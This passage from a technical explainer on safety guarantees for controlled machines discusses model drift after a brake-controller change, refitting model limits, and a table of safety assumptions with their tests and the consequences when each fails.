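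Machines also change through wear, ageing batteries, new loads and software updates. Old test data may then no longer represent the machine, as can also happen after a change of controller. To see the effect of such a change, Lützow and colleagues doubled a gain in the brake's pressure controller and ran a ninth test. The pressure rose faster than before, and the old model did not enclose part of the run between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds.

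They then enlarged two of the model's limits, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73, so that the sets contained the new run. That run is not independent evidence for the new model, because the software set the limits to fit it. If engineers have no data from the changed system yet, they can enlarge the limits by judgement, but Lützow and colleagues note that this gives no statistical guarantee.

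For slow changes, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as an input to the Gaussian process, so that older measurements count for less. A sudden change, such as a fan starting, still requires an online check.

The table summarises the tests and what happens if each assumption is false.

| Assumption | Test | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Compare recorded next states with $F(s,a)$, one step at a time | The kernel may include doomed states |
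| Validity throughout the region visited | Check the model online and record where the machine goes | The proof does not cover the new region |
| Correct failure set | Review incidents; compare sensor range with stopping distance | The machine can fail in a way the proof ignores |
| Start inside the kernel | Check at start-up and after every map or model update | There may be no safe action |
| Observed state | Look for states with the same reading but no common viable action | The controller may choose a fatal action in a safe state |
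| Actions carried out as commanded | Measure delay and full-power response | The computed kernel may be too large |
| Safety between steps | Record update times and limit movement between checks | The machine can fail between two safe states |
| No drift | Repeat conformance tests regularly and after changes | Earlier evidence may no longer apply |
| Deviations free to change | Estimate whether the deviation is constant | The result is safe but too cautious |
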